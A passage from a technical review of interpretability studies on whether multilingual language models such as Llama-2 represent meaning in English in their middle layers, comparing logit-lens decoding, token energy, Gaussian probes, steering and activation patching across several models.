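The first part is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax. Stollenwerk and colleagues apply this to training, where subtracting the mean vector from every token vector leaves all probabilities unchanged. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) states this result as a formal proposition. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) searches for tokens that a model barely saw in training. It tested versions of its method that remove the shared component, because that component can distort similarity scores without affecting predictions.

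Token energy includes the part of the hidden state that lies along a direction the token vectors share. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens with the vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the hidden state is (10, 0). Both logits are 20, so the model gives both tokens the same probability. But the hidden state has a cosine of 0.89 with each token vector, and its token energy is 108 percent.

The mean direction of the token vectors could have a large effect on energy in Llama-2. If the mean cosine between token vectors is 0.05, a state pointing along their mean would have an energy of about 430 percent. A state whose cosine with that direction was only 0.046 would get an energy of 20 percent from its component along the mean alone, though that component would make up only about 0.2 percent of its squared length. If the cosine grew to 0.069, the energy would reach 30 percent. The rise in energy over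 the last ten layers could therefore come largely from a shift that raises all logits together without making any word more likely.

Something similar happens at the output of other models. Stollenwerk and colleagues trained small models with 16 to 221 million parameters. In runs prone to instability, the final states had lined up with the mean vector, so subtracting it greatly reduced the largest cosine between those states and the token vectors.

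Moving a state along the mean direction still has some effect, because only the part of the score that all tokens share cancels, and tokens differ in how far they extend along that direction. Cancedda's dominant direction separates frequent from rare tokens. Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, found something similar in GPT-2, Pythia and GPT-J, where a linear function of the token vectors explained 86 to 89 percent of the variation in the logarithm of each token's average output probability. By editing token vectors along this direction, they could raise or lower a chosen token's probability up to twentyfold. Moving a state this way may therefore make common tokens more likely in general, but that gives little indication of whether the answer is "flower" or 花.

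A simple remedy is to subtract the mean token vector before computing any cosines. The numerator of the energy would then measure how much the scores differ between tokens. The random baseline would also be easier to interpret, because the published spectrum already describes the spread around the mean.

The formula gives all 32,000 tokens equal weight, so the makeup of the vocabulary also biases token energy. In landrewwray's measurements, inner products were generally positive between English words and more often negative between English words and East Asian characters. If the output vectors follow the same pattern, a state close to an English word will align with more of a vocabulary built around English than a state close to a Chinese word will. This could explain why the 70B model reached higher energies when translating into English than into Chinese.

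### How small an angle decides the word

The logit lens responds to much smaller changes of direction than token energy does. Suppose that 31,999 tokens have a logit of zero and "flower" has a probability of 0.9. Its logit then has to satisfy

e^logit = 9 × 31,999

which gives 12.6. Since a logit is about 138 times the cosine, the state needs a cosine of only 0.09 with the vector for "flower". The two vectors are still 85 degrees apart, and the component along "flower" makes up 0.8 percent of the state's squared length. If the other logits are scattered like those of a random state instead of all being zero, the required cosine rises to about 0.10, and the share to 1 percent.

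Favoring one word over another takes even less alignment. "Flower" is ten times as likely as 花 when its logit is 2.3 higher, which requires a difference of only 0.017 between the two cosines, or about one degree near a right angle.

The energy curve can stay flat while English appears. For example, suppose a state has an energy of 20 percent, and adding a component along the token vector for "flower" brings the cosine between the state and that vector to 0.09. If the vector is typical and the rest of the state is unrelated to it, the squared energy rises from 0.040 to 0.048, and the energy from 20 to 22 percent. The prediction goes from nearly uniform to nearly certain, but an average over prompts could easily hide the change in energy.

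If the state moved only towards the answer's vector, raising token energy from 20 to 30 percent would require a cosine of about 0.23 with that vector. The answer's logit would then be around 31, far more than a confident prediction requires. The final rise therefore probably also involves movement towards many tokens at once, or along the direction they share.

A three-dimensional model puts both measurements side by side. Let the English word have the vector (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and the Chinese word (0.8, 0.6, 0). As in the sketch of the concept space, the first coordinate represents language, the second represents the concept, and neither word uses the third. The two words are the entire vocabulary and span a plane evenly, so here the squared energy really is the share of the state's squared length in that plane. The odds below use the 70B model's scale of 138 logit points per unit of cosine:

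| State | Squared length outside the token plane | Token energy | Odds of English over Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.1, 0.995) | 99% | 10% | 16 to 1 |
| (0, 0.3, 0.954) | 91% | 30% | about 3,800 to 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0% | 100% | nearly a trillion to 1 |
| (0.141, 0.990, 0) | 0% | 100% | 1 to 1 |

The state in the second row has 91 percent of its squared length outside the token plane, yet the logit lens would decode it to English with near certainty. Its cosines with the two words are 0.24 and 0.18, and the difference of 0.06 becomes more than 8 logit points. The state in the last row lies completely in the plane, but it is exactly halfway between the words, so they get equal probability. Neither decodability nor concentration in the token plane therefore implies the other.

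The table also shows that the part of a state outside the token plane can affect the prediction. Normalization fixes the total length, so a larger third coordinate leaves less for the other two. This brings the odds closer to even without changing which word leads. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that work this way in several models, including the 7B Llama-2. These neurons write mainly to directions that the unembedding barely amplifies. Their output makes the hidden state longer, so normalization scales down everything else, and the model becomes less confident while its top token usually stays the same. The rest of the state can therefore affect the next-token distribution even when token energy is low, although the paper's description of the orthogonal component suggests otherwise.

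Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, gives a more general reason why the two kinds of measurement disagree. When a change to a hidden state changes the logits, their total squared movement, after removing any shift they share, is a sum over all pairs of tokens, with equal weight on every pair. For small changes, the effect on the predicted distribution is a sum over the same pairs, each weighted by the product of the two tokens' probabilities. Almost all pairs in a vocabulary involve implausible tokens, so these pairs dominate the first sum but contribute almost nothing to the second.

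In Xu's example, a model gives "cup" and "glass" equal probability, so raising one logit slightly and lowering the other by the same amount changes the prediction. Making the same change to the logits of two very improbable tokens has almost no effect. Like Xu's first quantity, token energy counts every token equally, though it differs in using cosines and keeping the shared shift. It can therefore change little when a small movement switches the prediction between "flower" and 花, or change a lot when a large movement affects only tokens with negligible probability.

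### What each measurement can test

The energy figures are no reason to doubt the logit lens results on decodability, because a state with 20 percent token energy can easily contain a component large enough to make "flower" nearly certain.

Token energy is only an indirect test of concentration. A better test would subtract the mean token vector, fold in the gain and report the share of squared length along the strongest principal components. A random direction has 25 percent of its squared length in the top quarter of the components, so a markedly lower share in the middle layers would be evidence that the model keeps information away from the output directions. The final layer would be a second point of comparison, since the model predicts the next word from its states.

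Neither token energy nor decoding to English tests whether the model uses the information being measured. Low energy fits the idea of a concept space, but it equally fits an English word that makes up 1 percent of a state that mostly holds other information. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need probes that don't rely on the output vectors, or experiments that change the state.

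## What other probes and other models show about the English signal

The evidence for English in Llama-2's middle layers comes from one probe, the logit lens, applied mainly to one family of models trained mostly on English text. If the logit lens produces the signal, a probe that ignores the output token vectors should find less English in the same hidden states. If the training text produces it, models trained on a different mix of languages should decode to other words. Later studies have tried both changes, and both affect the result. These studies can't settle which language, if any, a model really works in, because nobody can observe that without a probe.

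### A probe that ignores the output vectors

Bayazit and colleagues compared the raw logit lens, the tuned lens and a Gaussian mixture model in up to 12 models and 27 languages. The mixture model describes each language's hidden states as a cloud with a centre and a spread, and estimates how likely a new state is to belong to each cloud.

To fit the clouds, the group took up to 100 texts per language and recorded the hidden states at every layer. They kept the principal components that hold 98 percent of the variance and calculated the mean and standard deviation of each component for each language. A new state then gets one score per language:

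score = −½ × sum of ((state − mean) ÷ standard deviation)² − sum of log(standard deviation)

Both sums run over the components, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This calculation doesn't use the unembedding matrix, so a bias in the output vectors can't affect the result.

The group compared the probes on ordinary text, where no single next word is correct. INCLUDE supplied 882 question-answering prompts in ten languages other than English, PUD supplied parallel sentences in 21 languages, and a third source added six more languages. The researchers examined five positions from the middle of each text onwards. For the two lenses, they generated short continuations from intermediate layers and used a program to identify the language of each one.

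Three measures summarize the results. Dominance is the highest probability that a probe gives to any language. The pivot rate is the share of prompts for which the top language differs from the language of the prompt. Agreement is the share of prompts for which two probes have the same top language. A pivot need not involve English, since a Portuguese prompt whose top language is Spanish also counts.

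Two probes can indicate different languages for the same state even when both work correctly. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates and the unembedding uses only the first. The logit for "flower" equals that coordinate, and the logit for "fleur" is its negative. The second coordinate encodes the language of the text. States from French text centre on (2, 5) and states from English text on (3, −5), with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. At (2, 5) the logits are 2 and −2, so the logit lens makes "flower" about 55 times as likely as "fleur". But (2, 5) is also the French centre and lies about ten standard deviations from the English one, so the Gaussian probe classifies the state as French with near certainty.

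The Gaussian probe gives limited evidence about whether Llama-2's intermediate states represent English words or concepts that belong to no language. Each cloud is labeled with the language of the text it came from, so a French prompt should land in the French cloud as long as its state keeps a clear trace of the input. The state could keep that trace in either case. A French prompt that landed in the English cloud would be more informative.

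The probe's confidence can also be inflated, because it adds up small differences between components as if they were independent. If 100 components each favour French by 0.1 points, the total is 10 points, or odds of about 22,000 to 1, even if many of them reflect the same underlying difference. A dominance of 0.9 from this probe therefore doesn't mean the same as 0.9 from a lens. The clouds could also differ because of script or tokenization rather than language. Bayazit and colleagues found similar results for questions about science, social science and the humanities, so subject matter is an unlikely explanation, but this doesn't rule out script or tokenization.

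### How four models differ

The group ranked the models by their accuracy on INCLUDE, as a rough measure of how multilingual each one is. Llama-2-7B scored barely higher than GPT-2, which reached 26.2 percent. Four models show how much the results vary:

| Model | INCLUDE accuracy | Decoding through the output vectors | Gaussian probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.7% | English words stay probable across the layers | Dominance drops early, then recovers; pivots to English and other languages |
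| OLMo-2-7B | 33.8% | Keeps an English bias | High dominance at nearly every layer |
| Aya-23-8B | 40.1% | Weaker English than Llama-2 | Dominance drops early, then recovers; a temporary surge of pivots to English |
| Apertus-8B | 53.1% | Weaker English still; target language rises earlier | Low dominance until late layers; pivots almost all to languages other than English |

In the third quarter of the layers, the Gaussian probe gave more probability to the prompt's language and less to English than the raw logit lens did. The gap was widest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1. So a good part of the English signal depends on reading the hidden states through the output vectors.

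Some of the English signal remains when the probe changes, however. Some Llama-2 prompts landed in the English cloud, and so did many Aya-23 prompts over a range of layers. A bias in the output vectors can't explain these cases. They could mean that the hidden states themselves lean towards English, or that the English cloud is wider than the others and takes in states that don't fit any cloud well.

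OLMo-2 was trained mainly on English, yet the Gaussian probe could distinguish the languages at almost every layer. The hidden states of other languages evidently did not merge with the English ones, although the lens still showed an English bias. Training mainly on English therefore may not be enough to make a model's hidden states English-like.

The probes also disagree throughout training. Bayazit and colleagues followed OLMo-2 and Apertus through ten checkpoints, from about 210 billion to 4 trillion training tokens, and found low agreement throughout for both models, especially Apertus. In OLMo-2, the Gaussian probe showed high dominance from the first checkpoint, while the lens results took the first 20 to 30 percent of training to settle. In Apertus, both results changed sharply between 20 and 40 percent of training, and dominance in the late layers then reached about 0.9.

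When a probe is almost undecided, tiny differences determine its top language, which can lower agreement. The group therefore also counted only confident pivots, where another language had a probability of at least 0.6. In OLMo-2, these were rare for the Gaussian probe but moderately common for the lens, and they slowly increased with training. So indecision can't account for all of the difference.

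Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, had little effect on pivot rates or entropies across the layers, apart from deviations in some models. The researchers had expected it to push models towards English, because instruction data is often less multilingual than the original training text.

Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison "cannot adjudicate which (if any) best reflects internal computation". They used one method from the geometric family, mostly on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and did not intervene on any hidden states. Their results do show that the logit lens percentage is not a direct measure of how much English a model uses.

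### Shared meanings without a shared word

If the concept picture is right, translations should have similar hidden states, which can be tested without a lens or language labels. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, as part of a broader proposal that language models represent inputs with the same meaning close together in the middle layers, whether the input is English, Chinese, program code or a picture. The name comes from a neuroscience theory about a brain region that links information from different senses.

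The group gave 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences to the 7- or 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, Llama-3, Baichuan-2 and BLOOM. At each layer, they measured the cosine between the two sentences' states at the last token. They subtracted the average cosine for pairs that were not translations, because a raw cosine is hard to interpret in so many dimensions. Translations were more similar than the other pairs, most clearly in the middle layers.

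This is compatible with the Gaussian results. If each state contains a part for meaning and a part for language, English and Chinese sentences differ in the language part whether or not they have the same meaning. Subtracting the baseline removes most of that difference and leaves the similarity in meaning. The Gaussian probe responds to the language part, so a state can share its meaning with an English sentence and still lie in the Chinese cloud.

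Wu and colleagues also extended the decoding result from word lists to natural text. They cut off 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia before a word and compared the probability of that word with that of its English translation. The English word was more probable from layer 17 to layer 31 of Llama-3. They also tested 10,000 English and Chinese sentences, estimating the language of the decoded tokens from how often each token occurs in different languages. English predominated in the middle layers of the Llama models, even on Chinese text. In Baichuan-2, which they describe as dominated by Chinese, English text instead passed through states that decoded to Chinese.

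BLOOM, whose training text was more balanced across languages, had no clear leading language in its middle layers. The tokens nearest to its hidden states there were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning, but translations still had similar hidden states. A shared representation of meaning therefore doesn't require states that decode to English, which favours the concept picture for this model.

The lack of a decoded language in BLOOM is less certain than the similarity, because Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens often just returns the input token in that model. In *LinguaMap*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) found instead that the first ten layers of BLOOM-7.1B decoded to the language of the prompt, with English below 10 percent throughout. A lens that only returned the input would produce the same pattern in the early layers.

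Tamo and colleagues also report cosines of 0.97 to 0.99 between parallel prompts in BLOOM's middle layers. These figures are weaker evidence than those of Wu and colleagues because they come from states averaged over all tokens, with no baseline subtracted. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) points out that the cosine between such averages depends on text length, and that some languages need 1.5 to 5 times as many tokens as English for the same sentence.

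Wu and colleagues ran similar tests on inputs other than human language:

- **Arithmetic:** The states for "5+3" were closer to those for "two plus six" than to those for expressions with a different value, although the two expressions have no number in common.
- **Code:** At 6,923 commas in Python lists, the middle layers of Llama-2 gave "and" a higher probability than the token that came next in the program. For 540 function arguments, the name of the argument's role, such as "start", led until the final layers.
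- **Sentence structure:** A sentence resembled its formal logical notation more than a version with two names swapped. BLOOM did little better than chance on this test.
- **Pictures and sound:** Images resembled their captions, and recordings their labels, more than mismatched ones. In LLaVA, a model that handles images, patches of plain colour decoded to the right colour word up to about 20 percent of the time.

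The comma result suggests that Llama-2 represents a list in code partly as it would a list in an English sentence. The researchers checked that "or" and "not" had lower probabilities than "and". But "and" is the most common of the three words in English, so a general bias towards common tokens could contribute to this difference. Comparing the probability of "and" at commas with its probability elsewhere in the code would be a stricter test.

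They saw this kind of bias directly in another experiment. When Llama-3 was about to produce a name, the logit lens almost always ranked "agent" above "recipient" and "theme", regardless of the named person's role in the sentence. The correct role ranked first only after they subtracted each word's average probability. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) proposes a more general remedy of subtracting the hidden states of two closely matched prompts and decoding the difference.

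Tuomi also compared five networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The same distinction decoded to almost entirely different tokens in each network, with an average overlap of 0.08 among the top ten. The word a lens returns can therefore depend on the starting weights. English translations are harder to dismiss as an effect of those weights because they appear in several independently trained models. Still, the result is a reason not to read a decoded word as the exact content of a state.

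### Steering other inputs with English words

Similar states could be a by-product of training that later layers do not use. To test this, Wu and colleagues changed hidden states and observed the output. In one experiment, they took the difference between the middle-layer states for "Good" and "Bad" and added it to Llama-3's states at the start of a Spanish or Chinese text. This shifted the sentiment of the continuation in the intended direction, and differences computed from English words worked about as well as those from Spanish or Chinese words. The intervention mostly preserved fluency and relevance.

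They avoided building this vector from output token vectors because the difference between the output vectors for "Good" and "Bad" might resemble that between "Bueno" and "Malo". If so, success would reveal little about the middle layers. The experiment therefore supports a shared direction for sentiment, but it doesn't show whether that direction represents an English word or a concept.

For code, pictures and sound, the researchers did use output token vectors, so these experiments are more relevant to the geometry of the output. Python's "range" function can take an end point alone or both a start and an end. At layer 17 of Llama-2, the researchers added the output vector for "start" minus the one for "end". At a high enough strength, this made the model write both arguments in up to 67 percent of 159 cases. The model wrote "0" as the first argument, not the word "start", so the added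 vector did more than raise its own word's logit.

Researchers gave Chameleon, a model that handles both images and text, pictures with two colours. For the patches of one colour, they replaced the hidden states with the output vector for a new colour word minus the vector for the old one. At the best layers, the model correctly named both the new colour and the untouched one in more than 80 percent of the 48 cases. The vector did not simply bias every answer towards the new word. In SALMONN, an audio model, adding the name of another animal changed how likely the model was to classify a sound as coming from a mammal.

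These results are limited evidence that the models use components along output token vectors. Later layers respond when those components are changed, so the middle of these models is not isolated from the output geometry. But the effect often depended on a large artificial change, and a model that responds to a strong component may still make little use of the weaker one that is normally there.

One of the arithmetic results doesn't clearly show that the intervention affected the models' reasoning. When the prompt called for "4=1+3", the intervention made the models write 2 instead of 3 and then complete the equation as "4=1+2+1", in over 90 percent of cases at the best settings. Wu and colleagues take the extra "+1" as a sign of changed reasoning, but once "4=1+2" has been written, the missing 1 can be worked out from the text alone. The intervention in Llama-2 also came at layer 30, and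 the 7B model has only 32 layers, so it may have changed little more than the choice of the next number.

### Does the decoded language follow the training mix?

Baichuan-2's Chinese-leaning middle layers suggest that English has no special status beyond its share of the training text. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, tested this more systematically. For each of four languages they chose one English-centred model that developers had trained further on that language, and one that had learned from a mix of languages from the start:

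| Language | Further training of an English-centred model | Mixed training from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Swallow: 90% Japanese, 10% English | LLM-jp-3: 48.6% Japanese, 45.8% English |
| Chinese | ChineseLLaMA2: 100% Chinese | Baichuan2: English and Chinese, shares undisclosed |
| French | Claire-Mistral: 100% French | Lucie: 32.1% French, 33.3% English |
| Arabic | SambaLingo-Arabic: 75% Arabic, 25% English | Jais: 29.4% Arabic, 59.0% English |

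The study used 166 sets of parallel words and allowed answers of several tokens, not just single tokens. At each layer it took the probability of the first token, fed that token to the model, took the probability of the second, and multiplied the results. The first token's probability carries most of the information about language, since a model that has just received the start of a Japanese word is likely to finish it.

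On fill-in-the-blank prompts in the four languages, Llama-2 decoded to English in its middle layers. The models with further training decoded to a mixture of languages, and most still favoured English. The models with mixed training mainly decoded to the language of the prompt, with little English.

Swallow's result makes sense given its whole training history. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that Swallow's further training used 100 billion tokens. Llama-2 had already been trained on 2 trillion. The combined text was therefore about 86 percent English and 4 percent Japanese, although the added tokens were mostly Japanese. Those tokens had a larger effect than their share suggests, but they didn't displace English.

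The relation is not proportional, though. Jais was trained on twice as much English as Arabic, yet it still decoded mainly to Arabic. For a model to decode mainly to a language, that language seems to need a substantial share of the training data from the start, but not a majority. The study can't identify a threshold because it has only two models per language, and they also differ in vocabulary and design. The French and Arabic results have further weaknesses. Lucie sometimes favoured English, perhaps because some of the English answers are also French words, and the researchers could not check GPT-4's Arabic translations.

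For translation, the decoded language also depended on the prompt. When LLM-jp-3, a Japanese and English model, translated the French "préparation" into Chinese, it passed through the Japanese word 準備 before producing the Chinese 准备. Llama-2 passed through the English fragment "prepar", and Swallow passed through both. In the models with mixed training, a language similar to the source tended to lead first, then one similar to the target, and then the target itself. Zhong and colleagues call this a "Probabilistic Cascade".

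The pattern is hard to reconcile with a model that always translates into English and back, but it fits the idea that a state decodes to the nearest well-trained word. It could arise even if LLM-jp-3 doesn't translate through Japanese, because 準備 and 准备 are forms of the same word and their output vectors may be close together. The earlier version of the study also found an exception, in which Swallow's middle layers gave Japanese a higher probability when the target was French than when it was Chinese.

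Zhong and colleagues also looked for the cultural bias that the Llama-2 study had only conjectured. They wrote 49 questions about "our country" and compared the answer for the United States with the answer for the country they associated with each language. When asked in Japanese for the official language of "our country", Llama-2 answered "English". On such questions, the American answer stayed probable through most of Llama-2's middle layers, whereas the Japanese answer became more probable much earlier in Swallow and LLM-jp-3. The English-leaning middle layers may cause this bias, but training on far more text about the United States could also be enough to cause it, and the study did not intervene to separate the two explanations.

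Studies of other multilingual models with broader training have reached different results. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, studied four models, including Aya-23-35B, and concluded that language models make decisions about meaning in English. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) instead found that Aya-23 activates languages related to those in the translation task, rather than using English as a single pivot. Bayazit and colleagues found a temporary English phase in the 8B version with their Gaussian probe. These differences within one model family suggest that the task and the measure matter as much as the training languages.

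Some newer models' layers still decode to English. In Qwen3-32B, Tamo and colleagues found that English ranked first among the decoded languages until layer 55, even when the whole prompt was in another language. However, only about 45 percent of the model's answers to the test's exam questions were in the intended language. Some of the English decoded from its layers may therefore appear because the model was about to answer in English.

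In the same study, researchers retrained only the last two layers of Qwen3-32B. For questions in another language with English instructions, this raised the share of answers in the right language from 8 to over 99 percent on one benchmark. As expected, the unchanged earlier layers still decoded largely to English. The model can therefore answer in another language even when its middle layers decode to English, and a small part of the network can control the output language.

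Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, gave mathematics problems in 11 languages to three models that write out their reasoning, and followed the correct answers through the models' layers. The answers emerged in much the same way in each language, and the researchers describe the shared path as centred on English. This finding is similarly ambiguous. The answers are numbers, so decoding them can't identify a language, and the paths would also resemble the English one if all languages shared a neutral path.

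*The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues against the English account partly on the basis of performance. Newer models sometimes do better in other languages than in English, which would be surprising if they had to convert every problem into English first. This is evidence against English as a required intermediate step, but not against a concept space that leans towards English.

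### Tied embeddings and the missing energy measurements

All these comparisons concern decodability or similarity. Extending token energy to other models raises a separate problem, because some of them build their token vectors differently. Besides the unembedding matrix, a transformer needs an input embedding matrix, which converts each input token into the first hidden state. Llama-2 keeps the two matrices separate, while some other models save memory by using one matrix for both, which is called weight tying.

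*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compares tied and untied versions of similar models. Because separately trained models use different axes, the paper fits a linear map from one matrix to the other, then averages the cosine between each token's two vectors across tokens. For OLMo-1B, the tied matrix had a cosine of 0.72 with the untied model's output matrix and 0.53 with its input matrix. Comparing GPT-Neo with Pythia gave 0.64 for the output matrix and 0.51 for the input matrix. A tied matrix therefore resembles an output matrix more than an input matrix.

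The bias arises because, early in training, the output layer contributes much larger corrections to the shared matrix than the input layer does. Amplifying the input layer's corrections reduced the bias, which confirmed this explanation.

Tying the input and output embeddings changes what token energy measures in the early layers. A tied model's first hidden state is an output token vector, apart from any scaling, so its energy is typically about 100 percent before the first layer runs. In the untied OLMo-1B, the cosine between a token's input and output vectors averages only 0.012 without a fitted map.

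The effect can last well beyond the first layer because the residual stream carries the embedding forward. If the updates are at right angles to the embedding and make the state three times as long as the embedding, the embedding supplies a ninth of the squared length. For a typical token, that ninth alone gives an energy of 33 percent, slightly more than Llama-2-70B reaches at its last layer. This energy comes from the current input token, not from the word the model is about to predict.

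High token energy at the input layer doesn't make a tied model's prediction easier to decode there. Lopardo and colleagues trained a tuned lens on the tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B. At the input layer, the lens's predictions differed from the model's final output by about 9.2 bits in the tied version and 7.0 bits in the untied one. They did not measure token energy, so the calculated effects of tying still need an experimental check.

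GPT-2 and Gemma tie their input and output embeddings, while Llama 3 and OLMo 2 do not. Qwen3 ties them in models of up to 4 billion parameters, but not in those of 8 billion or more. A difference in energy between a small and a large Qwen3 model could therefore come from tying, size, or the way each model represents language.

No published study appears to have recomputed token energy on newer models. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) comes closest. It uses a learned direction for each language at each layer, computes the cosine between these directions and every output token vector, and assigns each token to the language with the highest cosine. This shows how the vocabulary divides among languages, but not how strongly a hidden state as a whole points towards the vocabulary. A useful comparison of token energy across newer models would have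 to report both the random baseline and the energy of each model's first hidden state.

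## Experiments that swap language and concept inside the model

Activation patching tests whether later layers use the information a probe finds in a hidden state. A researcher copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another run and observes how the output changes. If a state from a prompt about books makes the model answer "book" to a prompt about lemons, the state carries the concept in a form that later layers use.

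### Copying a state from one prompt to another

Dumas and colleagues used this method on Llama-2-7B, with the same kind of word-translation prompts as the original study. Each experiment pairs two prompts that differ in both concept and languages. For example, the source prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German "Buch" (book), and the target prompt asks for the Chinese translation of the French "citron" (lemon). The experiment then has four steps:

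1. Run the model on the source prompt and save the hidden state at the last position after a chosen layer.
2. Run the model on the target prompt and overwrite the state at the last position, after the same layer, with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish the computation. They can still read the states at earlier positions of the target prompt, including those for "citron".
4. Compare the probabilities of "lemon" and "book" in Chinese and in Italian.

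The group repeated this for each of the model's 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, and averaged the results over 200 pairs of prompts:

| Patched layer | Most probable answer | What the copied state contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) | Nothing that changes the answer |
| 12 to about 16 | "limone" ("lemon" in Italian) | The output language |
| From about 16 | "libro" ("book" in Italian) | The output language and the concept |

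The answer "limone" appears in neither prompt. At layers 12 to 16, the copied state already contains the instruction to answer in Italian, but not yet the concept of a book. The later layers therefore get the concept of a lemon from the target prompt, as they normally would.

Patching before layer 12 has no effect because the two states are interchangeable at that stage. To check this, Dumas and colleagues took states from prompts with the usual layout but with random words paired in random languages, so no output language could be inferred. Copying these states at layers 0 to 11 did not reduce accuracy. Copying states from a prompt with no examples did reduce it, from layer 4 onwards. The early state at the last position seems to mark only where the answer should go.

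This order of events fits poorly with the popular view that the model works in English and translates at the last moment. In Llama-2-7B, information about the output language reaches the last position around layer 12, but the English word becomes decodable only around the middle of the network. So when "flower" becomes decodable, the last position already contains the information that the answer should be in Chinese. The model could still represent an English word and translate it later.

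*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) extends the method to word order. When Llama 3 8B translates the German for "red apple" into French, where the noun comes first, its middle layers decode to "apple" before any French word appears. When it translates from French into German, they decode to the English adjective instead. The English words therefore follow the order of the target language, which wouldn't happen if the model first produced an English phrase and then translated it.

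Patching gave a similar result. For a prompt about a green car in French and one about a red chair in Dutch, the copied state changed the word order from layer 14, the language from layer 17 and the content from layer 19. Language changed before content in all nine combinations of three models and three kinds of sentence. One of the models was mGPT, which has balanced training data and shows no English signal through the logit lens, so the output language doesn't need an English phase to appear before the content.

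The order may still depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues note that parallel work on recalling facts in several languages found the opposite order.

### Why averaging over languages is informative

Two explanations fit the results for "limone" and "libro". One is that the model represents concept and language independently. A state for "Buch" would then be roughly a sum:

state = concept of a book + signal for German + everything else

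The model could read the concept from this state whatever the input language, and would need only one way of producing words in each output language.

The other explanation is that concept and language are always entangled. The model would represent "book" as a specifically German concept and need a separate mechanism to convert it into the Chinese one. Ten languages would require 90 such mechanisms, one for each ordered pair, compared with ten output mechanisms if concepts are independent of language.

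To separate language from concept, Dumas and colleagues averaged the hidden states for the same concept across five translation prompts, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages and five different output languages. They then put the average into a prompt for translating a different word from French to Chinese. This time they patched the position of the word to be translated, at a chosen layer and every later one, because the last position seems to collect the concept over several layers.

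Averaging preserves the concept part and weakens the rest if the concept part is the same in every language, but it weakens every version if each language has its own. For example, suppose five languages encode "book" with a value of 1 along five perpendicular directions. The average then has a value of 0.2 along each direction, so a mechanism that reads the German version would receive a fifth of its usual signal.

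Patching in the average gave the Chinese word for the source concept a higher probability than patching in a state from a single prompt, as long as the patch began by about layer 15. After that, the last position already contained the original concept.

Averaging can also help by removing noise, so as a control the group averaged over five sets of example words with the languages fixed at German and Italian. The probability did not increase. The benefit therefore came from combining languages. They compare this to a majority vote, in which the other languages outweigh a word that leads to a slightly wrong concept in one language.

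Averaging over languages also helped in Llama-2-70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. However, the range of layers that produced the right concept in the wrong language was less distinct in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, so language and concept probably appear at closer layers in those models.

The group also tested whether the averaged states are useful for more than producing a single word. They inserted the states into prompts that ask for a definition, and Llama-2-7B's definitions were about as close to dictionary entries as when it was given the word itself, or closer. States from translation prompts worked about as well as states from definition prompts, so the model seems to represent a concept in much the same way for both tasks.

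### What "independent of language" leaves open

The averaging experiment is strong evidence against separate German, Dutch and Chinese versions of each concept, but much weaker evidence against the view that the middle layers hold English words. If the model turned "Buch", "boek" and 书 into the English word "book", all five states would contain that word, and averaging would preserve it. The mechanism that turns English into Chinese would then receive a cleaner input than usual, and the translation would improve.

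*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of states patched into EuroLLM-1.7B, a model whose text was about half English for most of its training. The first were concepts averaged over language pairs that did not include English. The second came from a prompt that copies an English word. If the model works with English words, the states from the English prompt should be the best possible ones.

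The English states were initially the most effective for answers in English, but for answers in Chinese or Russian they did no better than the average over other languages, and sometimes did worse. This is only weak evidence that the model uses a concept rather than an English word, because the English states came from a single kind of prompt, while the others benefited from averaging over dozens of language pairs.

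Körner and colleagues also qualify the finding that averaging improves translation. They checked whole words by hand, whereas the earlier study had measured the probabilities of first tokens. For most language pairs, the averaged states did at least as well as normal translation. But some of the gain came from resolving ambiguity. The French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and the patch changed the answer from "avocado" to the expected "attorney". In other cases, the model stopped copying French words that are also English words and, for example, translated "tour" as "tower".

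These cases are what we would expect if languages share a concept inside the model, but they don't show a better ability to translate. Most languages have different words for "lawyer" and "avocado", so averaging across languages leaves only the intended meaning. The size of the improvement therefore depends partly on how many ambiguous words the test contains.

Evidence from whole sentences is ambiguous about English in the same way. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, reasoned that if a model has a separate mechanism for each pair of languages, some pairs should work unusually well or badly. They measured the quality of translations between 24 languages. The sum of one number for the source language and one for the target language explained 93 percent of the variation in Llama-3.1-8B and 88 percent in Aya-23-8B, which leaves little room for mechanisms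 specific to a pair. But a model that translates everything through English would produce the same pattern, because the quality of its translations would depend on how well it turns the source into English and English into the target.

### A switch to English that carries no content

Qian and Scherrer examined language and content separately in whole sentences. They looked for passages that Gemma-3-4B translates well in one direction but poorly in another, for example well from Hindi to English but poorly from Kashmiri to Chinese. Then, one layer at a time, they copied the state at the last position of the successful prompt into the failing prompt. The patch applied only to the first generated token.

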